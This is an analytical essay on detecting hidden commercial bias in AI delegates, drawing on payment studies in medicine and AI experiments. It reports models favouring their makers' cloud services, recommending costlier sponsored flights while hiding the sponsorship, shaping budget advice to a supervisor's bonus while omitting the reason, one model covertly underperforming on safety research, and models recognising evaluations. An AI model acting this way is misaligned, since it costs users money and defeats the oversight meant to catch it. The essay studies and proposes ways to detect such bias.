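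A third kind of benchmark, used in medicine, is the same person's behaviour before they were paid. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,313 American surgeons who carried out four common types of operation between 2011 and 2021. Of these, 5,933 received a payment from Intuitive Surgical, which made nearly all the surgical robots in use at the time. The share of their operations that used a robot rose from 0.8% before the first payment to 11.6% after it. Among surgeons who never received a payment, weighted to resemble the others in age, experience and type of hospital, it rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The increase was 9.9 percentage points larger among the paid surgeons.

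Larger payments went with larger increases. Surgeons who received $500 or less went from 1.5% to 3.7%, and those who received more than $10,000 went from 0.4% to 17.0%. However, most of the payments were for education and training, which surgeons need before they can operate safely with a robot. Loh and colleagues also had no data on which hospitals owned a robot. A hospital that buys one will probably send its surgeons for training and then expect them to use it, so payments and robotic operations would rise together even if the money influenced nobody. The company may also pay its keenest users the most. The payments may therefore account for only part of this strong pattern.

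In some fields there may be hardly anyone left to serve as a benchmark. A study of implanted heart defibrillators covered 4,435 doctors, 145,900 patients and four manufacturers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Devicemaker payments may influence cardiologists' implant choice, study finds*, 94% of the doctors had received money from a manufacturer, and between 38.5% and 54.7% of patients got a device from the company that had paid their doctor the most. The median payment was $1,211, according to ICIJ's *Heart doctors more likely to implant devices from manufacturers that pay them*. The neutral rate would be 25% only if the four manufacturers had equal market shares. The researchers said that payments might not be the only factor. For example, a manufacturer might pay doctors who already prefer its devices.

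Much of the influence researchers have found in medicine affects choices within the defensible range. *Associations Between Industry Payments to Physicians for Antiplatelet Drugs* suggests that payments may matter most in "gray zone" decisions, where a treatment could be useful but is neither clearly called for nor clearly wrong. According to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, earlier research mostly examined how doctors switch between drugs that work equally well, and several studies strongly suggest that payments cause some of the switching. A panel reviewing these prescriptions one at a time would have had no reason to object to any of them.

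Reviewers could use the surgeons' before-and-after comparison on an AI delegate. If the delegate's supplier signs a commission deal with an insurer in June, reviewers can compare how often the delegate chose that insurer before and after the deal. They do not need to know the neutral rate, as long as it stayed the same. To detect a rise from 20% to 22%, they would need about 6,500 decisions from each period, or a year of decisions from 130 users both before and after the deal. The two periods together require about four times as many decisions as a comparison with a known benchmark.

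The comparison fails if something else changes in June. The insurer might cut its prices as part of the deal, or the supplier might switch to a new AI model that month. A supplier that has taken commissions from the start has no earlier period to compare, although a copy of the delegate trained without the commercial incentive could provide a benchmark.

### What a supplier could answer, and what it could hide

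A supplier accused of bias could answer that the affiliated option is better. It may have signed deals only with good insurers, so a loyal delegate would choose them 35% of the time. Reviewers who assumed a neutral rate of 20% would then wrongly accuse the delegate of bias. They could test the supplier's answer by looking at how the choices turned out, as Pool and colleagues did with the funds that stayed on the menu.

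Insurance results are harder to measure because most tenants make no claim in a given year. Suppose the affiliated policy is worth £20 a year less to the average tenant than its rival, and results for individual tenants have a standard deviation of £200. Reviewers would need about 1,570 tenants with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups would also have to be alike. If the delegate tends to buy the affiliated policy for people who leave their bicycles at stations, that policy will have more claims for reasons unrelated to its quality. The surest way to make the groups alike is to assign policies at random when the delegate considers two equally good.

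The supplier could also answer that the delegate knows things the brokers do not. This may be impossible to refute for a single purchase, but it is less convincing over thousands, because private information about tenants should favour the affiliated insurer in some cases and its rivals in others. The supplier would have to explain why the information so often favoured the insurer that pays it a commission. Estate agents had such an explanation, since their own homes were often in better condition than the early comparisons allowed for. A supplier might have one too, but it would have trouble explaining why the delegate began to prefer a different insurer when that insurer became the one paying the commission.

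Access to the data is a more practical obstacle. A user sees only her own purchases, while the supplier can see every decision its delegate makes. Users could pool their records through a consumer group, and a few dozen volunteers might be enough to detect a two-point tilt if the neutral rate were known. But they would have to share details of their spending, and the group would need to know which options were affiliated. A regulator with legal powers could demand the full records, as American insurance regulators did when they examined the disability insurer Unum. Auditors have an advantage because companies must open their books to them.

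Finally, a supplier could limit the tilt to the decisions that pay it most. Suppose one decision in 50 is about a mortgage, and the user loses £500 whenever the delegate chooses the affiliated lender unnecessarily. The delegate picks that lender for 30% of mortgages instead of 20%, and is neutral in everything else. The user loses an average of £50 a year, twice what she would lose from a two-point tilt across all her decisions. But the delegate's overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, so a reviewer who looked only at that rate would need about 315,000 decisions to notice, compared with 137 mortgage decisions for a reviewer who looked at mortgages separately.

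A reviewer who tests 40 types of decision separately at the 5% level should expect two false alarms from a neutral delegate. Dividing the 5% among the 40 tests mostly solves this problem. This stricter threshold raises the number of mortgages needed from 137 to about 280, which is still manageable with pooled records.

A delegate could also hide its bias by favouring the affiliated option when the commission is large and avoiding it when the commission is small. Suppose that five of the 50 decisions pay the supplier £100 for an affiliated choice and the other 45 pay £2. A neutral delegate would make one affiliated choice in the first group and nine in the second, earning the supplier £118. A biased delegate could make five in each group, earning the supplier £510. Both would pick the affiliated option in 20% of their decisions. Reviewers can catch this by comparing the supplier's income,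 rather than the number of affiliated choices, with what a neutral delegate would have produced. Auditors already do something similar under AS 2810 when they consider the effect of a company's estimates on its earnings. To make the comparison, reviewers would need the supplier's commission agreements as well as its records of the delegate's choices.

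## What experiments on AI models show about favouring a supplier

Experimenters can give an AI model the same decision hundreds of times, changing a single detail, and the model won't remember earlier attempts. Nobody can rerun a surgeon's operations to see what he would have done without the robot maker's money. Experimenters can also give the decision to models whose makers have nothing to gain from it. These comparisons are better benchmarks than economists had for estate agents and fund menus, and since 2025 several teams have used them to look for commercial bias in AI models.

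### Comparing a model with models that have no stake

Programmers often need a service that several cloud companies sell, such as file storage or speech recognition. A competent programmer could defend using Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's. Some of these companies also make AI models that write code. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built a test called VIBench around this overlap. It has 20 programming tasks that several providers' services could handle equally well, or nearly so.

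The researchers gave the tasks to ten models whose makers have ties to one of the cloud providers, and to three control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to any of the providers. They counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft, which offers them on its Azure cloud. Each task had four parts, each worded three ways, and each model answered every prompt five times. A program then searched the code for the names of providers' software and services. If an answer used two providers, each got half the credit.

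To measure a model's tilt, Catal and colleagues took the share of its answers that used its own provider (*p*₁) and subtracted the share of the controls' answers that used the same provider (*p*₀), task by task:

tilt = average over tasks of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers, and the controls used them in 28.2%, so its tilt was 18.8 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' rate is necessary because some services are common choices for every model. In one task, which involved passing messages between programs, Amazon's models used Amazon's service and all the others used Google's, so Gemini's choice of Google there is no evidence of bias.

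The table shows how much models favoured a supplier in single answers and in agentic work, where a model used software tools to write a ten-file project.

| Model | Affiliated provider | Tilt in single answers (points) | Tilt in agentic work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
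| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |

In single answers, the first six models in the table favoured their own provider and the last two avoided it, all to a statistically significant degree. The two that avoided their own provider make a deliberate company policy less likely. A policy of promoting Amazon's cloud, for example, would not easily explain why Nova Pro favoured Amazon while Nova-2 Lite avoided it.

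All seven models tested favoured their own provider in agentic work, and six did so significantly more than in single answers. Catal and colleagues repeated these tests with different agent software and found much the same pattern, except that Qwen 3.6 Plus no longer showed its small preference.

The control models varied widely in how often they used Google. In single answers, the rate was 18.9% for Grok-4.1 Fast, 33.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 44.7% for Nova-2 Lite, which is made by Amazon, a company with no reason to promote Google. Compared with Nova-2 Lite alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash would appear to favour Google by only about 2 percentage points. The agentic result is much harder to explain away, since Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google 71.4% of the time and no model from another company did so more than 41.8% of the time.

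Early choices also carried over into later ones. Each project included four later files whose tasks did not depend on the provider in the first file, such as a translation tool in a messaging project. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file of about 76% of its projects, and in those projects it chose Google 90.3% of the time in the later files. GPT-5.4 Mini started with its own provider in 41% of projects and then used it for 79.3% of the later choices. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba first in only 9 of 198 projects, but in those nine it used Alibaba for 77.8% of the later choices.

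These figures do not subtract the control results, and a model that favours Google would often use it in the later files regardless of its first choice. A human programmer might also stay with one provider to have a single account and bill. But that makes the carry-over more of a problem for a panel, because once a delegate has made one affiliated choice, the next is easier to defend as fitting with the first. For example, if the tenant's delegate opens an account for her at an affiliated bank, the bank's own contents insurance may come with a discount.

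The order in which a model reads its options can affect its choice as much as its affiliation does. In further agentic tests on some of the affiliated models, the prompt listed suitable services, and the models chose their own provider 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. The main experiment shuffled the order, so position does not explain its results. But a supplier that controls the list its delegate reads could heavily bias the delegate's choices without changing the model.

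Of these experiments, VIBench comes closest to in-range bias, because a reviewer who looked at any one program would have no reason to object to the provider it used. VIBench did not measure whether the programmer lost anything. Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent. The cause could be innocent, such as more of Google's documentation in Gemini's training data.

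### Changing who gains

An experimenter can test whether a commission influences a choice by giving one model the same facts several times and changing only who gains.

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, ran a similar experiment with an invented company. They asked eight models from eight laboratories, mostly small or older ones, how much the company should spend on a project. A memo disclosed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $9.84 million in half the trials, enough to earn the bonus, and $9.77 million in the rest, $30,000 short. When the forecast was short, cancelling a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign would have secured the bonus.

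Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and the request for a recommendation named the same recipient. Every version of the instructions also told it to be objective and to consider long-term value. Because a sensible adviser might recommend some cuts whenever a company is about to miss a target, whoever gets a bonus, So and Imas measured how much deeper the recommended cuts were when the forecast fell short, and compared that increase across the three reporting lines.

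The cuts deepened by 8.1% of the project's budget when the model reported to the chief executive, 4.3% when it reported to the auditor and 3.5% when it reported to the board. The evidence for the main contrast, the 3.8-point difference between the chief executive and the auditor, is borderline. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of −1.1 to +8.6 points, and the *p*-value is 0.065 in a one-sided test of the predicted direction and 0.129 in a two-sided test. As a check, the models also advised on buying a $75,000 machine, which would not have affected that year's operating income. The shortfall had no detectable effect on that advice.

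The average hides large differences between models. Five of the eight cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The average is not an estimate for AI models in general, because So and Imas, after pilot tests, deliberately included some models they expected to respond strongly and others they expected to respond weakly.

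A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the models favoured the person they reported to. The model reported to the chief executive in every trial, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The shortfall deepened the cuts by 12.2 points when the chief executive stood to gain and by 4.2 points when the other executive did. The difference of 8.0 points (one-sided *p* = 0.008) was in the same direction in all four models tested.

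In a third version, missing the target threatened the company's earnings guidance instead of anyone's pay. The cuts then deepened by 13.6 points, about as much as when the supervisor's bonus was at stake. The models may have treated their supervisor's bonus as one of the company's goals, which could lead to the same bad advice without any attempt to please him.

Spending $45,000 on the research programme instead of $75,000 saves exactly the $30,000 needed to reach the bonus target. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended exactly $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials, compared with 13 of 320 for those reporting to the auditor. No model recommended that figure in the 638 trials where the bonus was safe. This analysis is exploratory, according to So and Imas. A panel reading one of these files would see an ordinary budget cut, and only the comparison across trials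 shows that the bonus target probably determined its size.

In one trial, So and Imas could compare the model's reasoning with the explanation it gave the chief executive. In its reasoning, the model calculated that ending the research programme would raise income to $9.845 million and secure the bonus, then added that the bonus should not be the main reason. In its explanation, it recommended ending the programme because the lead chemist had left and margins were under pressure, and it omitted the bonus calculation. So and Imas point out that a short explanation leaves out many things, so the omission does not prove concealment. Other explanations mentioned the bonus openly, including 41% of those written for the auditor when the forecast fell short. A panel would notice the bonus in those explanations but would probably accept the one about the chemist, since a respectable adviser could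 have written it.

Next, So and Imas told the models how much future value a cut to the research programme would cost the company, from $70,000 to $400,000. The main contrast rose to 7.8 points across six models. This excludes DeepSeek R1, whose results went strongly the other way, and including it reduces the contrast to 4.2 points. In the six models, a threat to the bonus deepened the cuts by only 0.9 points under the chief executive but made them 6.9 points shallower under the auditor. This looks more like an auditor's suspicion of cuts that would earn the chief executive a bonus than like loyalty to the chief executive.

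When So and Imas explicitly told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the effect of the shortfall fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to identify any conflicts before recommending had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. With an AI delegate, though, the company that earns the commission would have to write the explicit instruction.

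OpenAI also found a difference between matched tasks, in a case where no supplier stood to gain. Its researchers took the same code and changed only names, comments and documentation to make a task look like either AI safety research or ordinary AI research, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the ordinary version. OpenAI's automated monitors had not flagged most of the sessions in which staff first noticed the problem, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy.

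### When the user pays twice as much

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used price as the benchmark in the flight experiment that *Just Ask for a Table* re-examined. Each model acted as a booking assistant and chose between two equally suitable flights, one from a sponsor that cost almost twice as much as the other. The operator's standing instructions suggested favouring sponsors but left the decision to the model. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines could not explain the results.

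Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Telling a model to serve only the customer usually made it recommend the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still did so more than 90% of the time.

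This bias is much easier to see than in-range bias because the expensive flight, like the overpriced convertible bonds, offers nothing extra and lies outside the defensible range. The neutral rate is therefore zero, and a panel that saw both fares could reject the choice after reading one file. To test for in-range bias, Wu and colleagues would have to give the sponsored flight a real advantage, such as leaving at nine in the morning instead of six, and a smaller extra cost. Some travellers would then be glad to pay more. The neutral rate would depend on how many, so a single recommendation would not prove bias.

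The results also show only how models respond to an operator's hint, not what they would do without one. A supplier that wants a biased delegate may need to add only one sentence to the instructions.

In an extension, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β(*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ*rc*₁

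Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The constant α measures a model's general tendency to recommend sponsors. If β is positive, the model recommends the sponsor less often when the extra cost is a larger share of the customer's wealth. If γ is positive, the model recommends the sponsor more often when the supplier earns more.

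Most models had a positive β, but γ was less consistent, so few of them behaved like a delegate that saves its bias for the decisions with the largest commissions. The positive β is less reassuring. It suggests that models hold back when the harm to the customer is large, but bias within the range of defensible choices mostly causes small harms. These models might favour sponsors even more readily if the extra cost to the customer were £20.

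Another experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to bias that a panel would miss. A customer asked to book a particular flight, and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. The sponsoring airlines were chosen at random, so an impartial assistant would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of the cases where it mentioned the flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights from any model, so the bias lay in tone and emphasis. On average, when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time.

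### Whether models prefer their own writing

An AI model might also favour text it wrote itself. This would matter if one company's model both wrote an insurer's sales material and chose the tenant's policy, or if an AI reviewer checked a delegate built on the same model.

In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Each model had also written some of the descriptions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to test whether models favoured their own descriptions after accounting for how popular those descriptions were with all the models and how strongly the choosing model favoured model-written text in general.

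For products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of text, the extra preference for their own writing was 1.9 points (*p* = 0.14). The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, so a large one is unlikely in these models, all released by 2024, but it could have missed a preference of 2 or 3 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question affects its business.

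Other studies have found different results. Żatuchin cites one by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 AI judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study found that when strong models prefer their own answers to checkable questions, the preference is mostly justified because those answers are correct. Several have found that a model favours text from its maker's other models by 3 to 12 points.

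The reanalysis also implies a limit on tests like VIBench. Comparing a delegate with unaffiliated models can reveal only the part of its bias that those models do not share. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Comparing the models with one another therefore shows almost no favouritism, even though each model favoured GPT-4's descriptions by at least 41 points more than people did.

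Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a different kind of strong preference. They asked models to match the names of AI products with pleasant and unpleasant words. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched the words in its own favour about 90% of the time when the rival was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini. Through the programming interface, where the model was not told what it was, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to chance. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT restored the preference. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

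Matching words is very different from buying insurance, but Lehr and colleagues also found effects when models assessed job candidates and AI technologies. A panel that tested GPT-4o through the programmers' interface would have found it neutral, although the website version was not. Reviewers should therefore test a delegate with the same instructions it has when serving users.

### Brand preferences that nobody intended

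Models can favour particular companies when no supplier gains from it. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, one with a real brand name and nine with invented names. A model that judged only the specifications would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time, but none of the three ever recommended an invented brand. A shopper might reasonably do the same, since a familiar name is some evidence that a product exists and works.

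In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each had a favourite for every topic. On average, the favourite appeared among the model's top five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers, and it persisted across different users and wordings of the question. A reviewer who saw a delegate recommend one insurer this consistently might wrongly suspect a commission.

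*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) traced some of these preferences to a stage of training. Models usually name Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they usually settle on Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then for a final pick. Across 102 models, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories. Parikh then examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The shift towards the recommended brands came mainly in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. That stage made the three models 11 to 24 points more likely to pick the recommended brand over the famous one.

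The training data contained almost no examples that could have taught the models these brand preferences directly. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one of the models, and found the brand the models now pick in three of the answers rated better and one of those rated worse. Parikh suspects that the preferences came from the AI models that judged the answers. GPT-4o was the judge for one of the three models, and preference training moved that model 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. If preferences can spread this way, a control with no commercial ties to a supplier may still have acquired some of the preferences of the supplier's model. A comparison with that control would then underestimate the bias.

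Parikh found mixed evidence on whether companies' models favour their own products. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A general policy of self-promotion would probably have covered these, Google's two best-known products.

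A delegate can be biased within the defensible range without anyone intending it. A tenant whose delegate tilts towards an affiliated insurer loses the same £20 whether the supplier planned the tilt or it emerged from preference training. Intent does affect what reviewers can prove. Suppose a supplier tests its delegate, notices that it already favours one insurer, and then signs a commission deal with that insurer. Comparing the delegate's choices before and after the deal would show no change. The commission has not influenced the delegate's choices, but the supplier now earns money from the tilt and has a reason not to correct it.

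### Delegates that outperform the controls or recognise the test

VIBench's estimator depends on the controls choosing about as well as a loyal version of the delegate would. Suppose a delegate understands cloud services better than any control, and uses Google's because they are the best for the task. It would have a positive tilt even though its choices helped the user. A supplier whose model is ahead of its competitors could give this defence whether or not it was true.

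Superior judgment is a weaker defence when models from different suppliers lean in different directions. On the same 20 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards Google, Nova Pro towards Amazon, and GPT-5.4 Mini towards Microsoft and OpenAI. Unless the services are equally good, these models cannot all be right when they disagree. This suggests that superior judgment does not explain the whole pattern, although it could still explain one model's leaning.

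So and Imas's method does not have this problem, because each model serves as its own control. Its ability is the same whether the bonus at risk is the chief executive's or a colleague's. OpenAI's matched tasks have the same advantage. The price test also works if the two flights are equivalent, but an exceptionally capable delegate might have learned that the cheaper airline was about to cancel its flight.

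Delegates that recognise a test are a growing problem. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra often recognises when it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, concluded that this made its own results less useful. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found even more signs of this awareness in the next version.

This would affect So and Imas's design most. A memo about a bonus that is $30,000 out of reach, followed by a question about cutting $75,000, looks like a test of integrity. A delegate that recognised the test could recommend the same budget in every version and appear neutral. The flight experiment is nearly as easy to recognise, because it instructs the model to favour sponsors and gives it a choice between two otherwise equal fares.

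Reviewers could compare the delegate with unaffiliated models without an artificial test, by giving those models tasks that the delegate has already completed for real users. The delegate would have had no test to recognise, and the unaffiliated models would have no reason to cheat. But this brings back the problem of a delegate that is better than the models it is compared with.

A supplier could avoid both problems by randomly varying its own financial interest during ordinary use. For each user, one of two insurers, chosen at random each month, would pay the supplier a commission. Reviewers would then compare how often the delegate chose each insurer with and without the commission. The delegate would have the same ability in both cases, and every purchase would be real. However, the supplier would have to cooperate, and the experiment would detect only a bias that responds to the current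 commission. Reviewers would miss a preference fixed during training unless the supplier also trained a copy of the delegate without the incentive.

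## Limiting the delegate's freedom inside the range

Economists have studied delegation, a problem much like range review, since the 1970s. A principal permits a set of actions, and an agent who knows more than she does, but has somewhat different aims, picks one. She cannot correct his aims by paying him. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, traces this work to a 1977 model by Bengt Holmström, which economists have used to explain why managers face spending caps and regulators set price ceilings. *Friend or Foe* (2025) applies delegation to AI, modeling an AI adviser that may be working against the person it advises but has to keep its reports admissible to avoid detection.

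In range review, the user is the principal, the delegate is the agent, and the defensible range is the permitted set. Professional opinion determines that set regardless of whether the delegate is biased, so a user who suspects bias might do better with a smaller set.

### A cap on each choice

Suppose the tenant's delegate is choosing how much contents cover to buy, and the insurer's commission grows with the amount. Amounts are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is £50,000. In the standard model, the right amount, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, and only the delegate knows it. If the delegate buys *a*, the tenant loses (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. A biased delegate chooses as if the right amount were θ + *b*. With *b* = 0.1, it buys £5,000 too much every time, and the tenant's expected loss is 0.1², or 0.0100.

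The tenant can forbid any amount above a cap, *c*. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the model to AI agents. For any cap above *b*, their formula makes her expected loss

*L* = *cb*² + (1 − *c*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3

The loss is smallest when (1 − *c*)² = *b*², so the best cap is 1 − *b*, and the loss at that cap is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. For *b* = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, or £45,000, and the expected loss is about 0.0087, only 13% less than with no cap.

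The cap achieves so little because it changes the delegate's choice only when the right amount is above 0.8. In the other four-fifths of cases, the delegate still buys £5,000 too much. For a tilt of *b*, the best cap removes a fraction 4*b*/3 of the loss, which is a third for a large tilt of 0.25 but less than 3% for a tilt of 0.02. Under the model's assumptions, the tenant can't do better by permitting a more complicated set of amounts.

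She is also unlikely to know *b*. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises the classic models for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Bergemann and colleagues show that, as long as no possible bias is too large, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average value of *b*². If the delegate is equally likely to be loyal or to have a tilt of 0.2, the cap is about 0.86. This cuts the expected loss from a biased delegate from 0.0400 to 0.0300, but creates a loss of about 0.0009 if the delegate is loyal, because it can no longer buy enough cover when the tenant needs a lot.

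The tenant also might not know how often each amount is the right one. For this case, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Among fixed rules, allowing complete freedom is best if *b* is at most 0.5, and allowing none is best if *b* is larger. A partly random rule does better. It always permits one low default amount, forbids the amounts just above it, and sometimes permits a higher interval with random ends. For *b* = 0.5, this lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. For *b* = 0.1, their formula gives 0.009999 instead of 0.0100, so even the best possible rule hardly reduces the loss from a small tilt.

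### Narrower ranges

Many of a delegate's decisions are between separate options, and a panel could write guidelines that rule out some of those options. A guideline might say, for example, that a policy for someone with an expensive bicycle must cover theft away from home. The benefit depends on how much the panel knows. In the example of 50 decisions a year, removing the two worst of the five options reduces the cost of a fully biased delegate from £1,000 to £300, and a loyal delegate can still buy the best option. If the guidelines remove two options more or less at random, the biased delegate costs the user £700, and even a loyal one costs her £250 because the best option is sometimes missing.

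Guidelines could instead exclude the options that pay the supplier most. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a principal who knows how biased the agent is towards each option but not how good the option is. In one example, a health service knows what each treatment costs, while the doctor knows how well it would work for the patient and receives a share of the cost. The health service can forbid treatments above a certain price. If the values of the options are independent, the best rule of this kind gives the principal at least a third of what she could get from the best possible set of permitted options.

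But even the best permitted set can be poor. Suppose there are five treatments, each with a one in five chance of working, and the doctor always prescribes the permitted treatment that pays him most. At least one of the five works for 67% of patients, but the one he prescribes works for only 20%, whatever the health service permits, because his choice does not depend on what he knows about the patient.

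The user does much better in the 50-decision example, where barring the affiliated option leaves the delegate no reason to choose badly among the other four. She loses only when the affiliated option was the best, which happens about ten times a year and costs her £10 each time, or £100 in total. The ban costs so little because there is always a second option almost as good and only one insurer pays a commission. If all five pay, she can bar only the ones that pay most. She also has to know which insurers pay, and the supplier may be the only one who can tell her.

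A user can narrow the range by fixing her criteria in advance. *Just Ask for a Table* tested a request to pick the cheapest listed flight with an acceptable schedule. This request reduced the share of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 2.4% in ten open models, and from 53.0% to 6.5% in two OpenAI models. Asking the model to act as the user's independent travel adviser, which leaves more room for interpretation, was much less effective, and the open models still recommended the sponsor 20.1% of the time.

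A rule based on price works better for choosing between two flights with similar schedules than for choosing insurance. The cheapest policy might have a high excess or an insurer that is slow to pay. The tenant could add a condition for each of these, but she would first have to learn which conditions matter, and that is much of the work she wanted to delegate.

### Comparing the options

Asking for a comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations and worked slightly better than the price rule. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight after making the table, so the table alone doesn't explain the result. The table does seem to have helped GPT-4o, which still recommended sponsored flights in 13% of trials when given only the price rule.

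In these trials the researchers supplied both flights. A delegate that does its own searching also decides which options to include in the table, as the doctor in McCulloch decided which options to present. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes the same danger in companies. It uses economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information behind the decision. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

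A comparison is also useless if every option in it is bad. In another test in *Just Ask for a Table*, models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. When a user described being in financial distress, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. A neutral table of payday lenders would not have shown this user that it was better to avoid them.

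A panel of brokers can also compare options, and it will learn more if the brokers don't know which one the delegate chose. Suppose a broker sees two policies from the defensible range, the one the delegate bought and another picked at random, and says which suits the tenant better. She cannot defer to the delegate's choice or look for reasons to defend it, so although she may often be wrong, her errors will not systematically favour the delegate.

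A broker can reveal a large bias in this way even if her estimates are noisy. Suppose her estimate of the difference in value between two options has a random error with a standard deviation of £40. She will prefer the delegate's choice about 73% of the time if it always buys the best of the five options, but only 50% of the time if it always buys the affiliated option. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 33 comparisons, which one year of decisions would provide. The panel doesn't need to know the neutral rate or have a list of affiliated options.

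However, the panel measures how well the delegate serves the user, so a low score could mean that the delegate is disloyal or that it is bad at judging insurance. Blind comparison is also much less sensitive to a small tilt than counting affiliated choices. If the delegate picks the affiliated option 30% of the time instead of 20%, the broker prefers its choices about 70% of the time instead of 73%. The panel would need about 2,000 comparisons to detect this difference, whereas a reviewer who knew the neutral rate would need 137 decisions to detect the tilt.

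### Drawing lots

If the panel accepts five policies, someone could draw one of them at random instead of letting the delegate choose. Several research funders award money this way, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The British Academy does so for its small research grants. Its Fellows first check whether each application is good enough, and the Academy then awards grants by lottery among the roughly 60% that pass.

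A lottery removes the supplier's influence over the choice, since a commission cannot change the result of a fair draw. In the 50-decision example, the lottery picks the affiliated option 20% of the time, which is the neutral rate. But the user still loses an average of £20 per decision, or £1,000 a year. She would lose as much with a delegate that always picks the affiliated option, and neither method uses what the delegate knows about her.

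*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* identifies the same problem in research funding, where a proposal can lose the draw to a clearly worse one. This does a funder little harm if its reviewers cannot rank the proposals above the threshold, but an AI delegate may know enough to rank the tenant's policies quite well.

A compromise is to have the delegate name two options, one of which is then drawn at random. A loyal delegate would name the best two, which would cost the user £250 a year. A biased delegate would name the affiliated option and the best of the others, which would cost her £550. The rule removes almost half of the harm from a biased delegate, but makes a loyal one noticeably worse.

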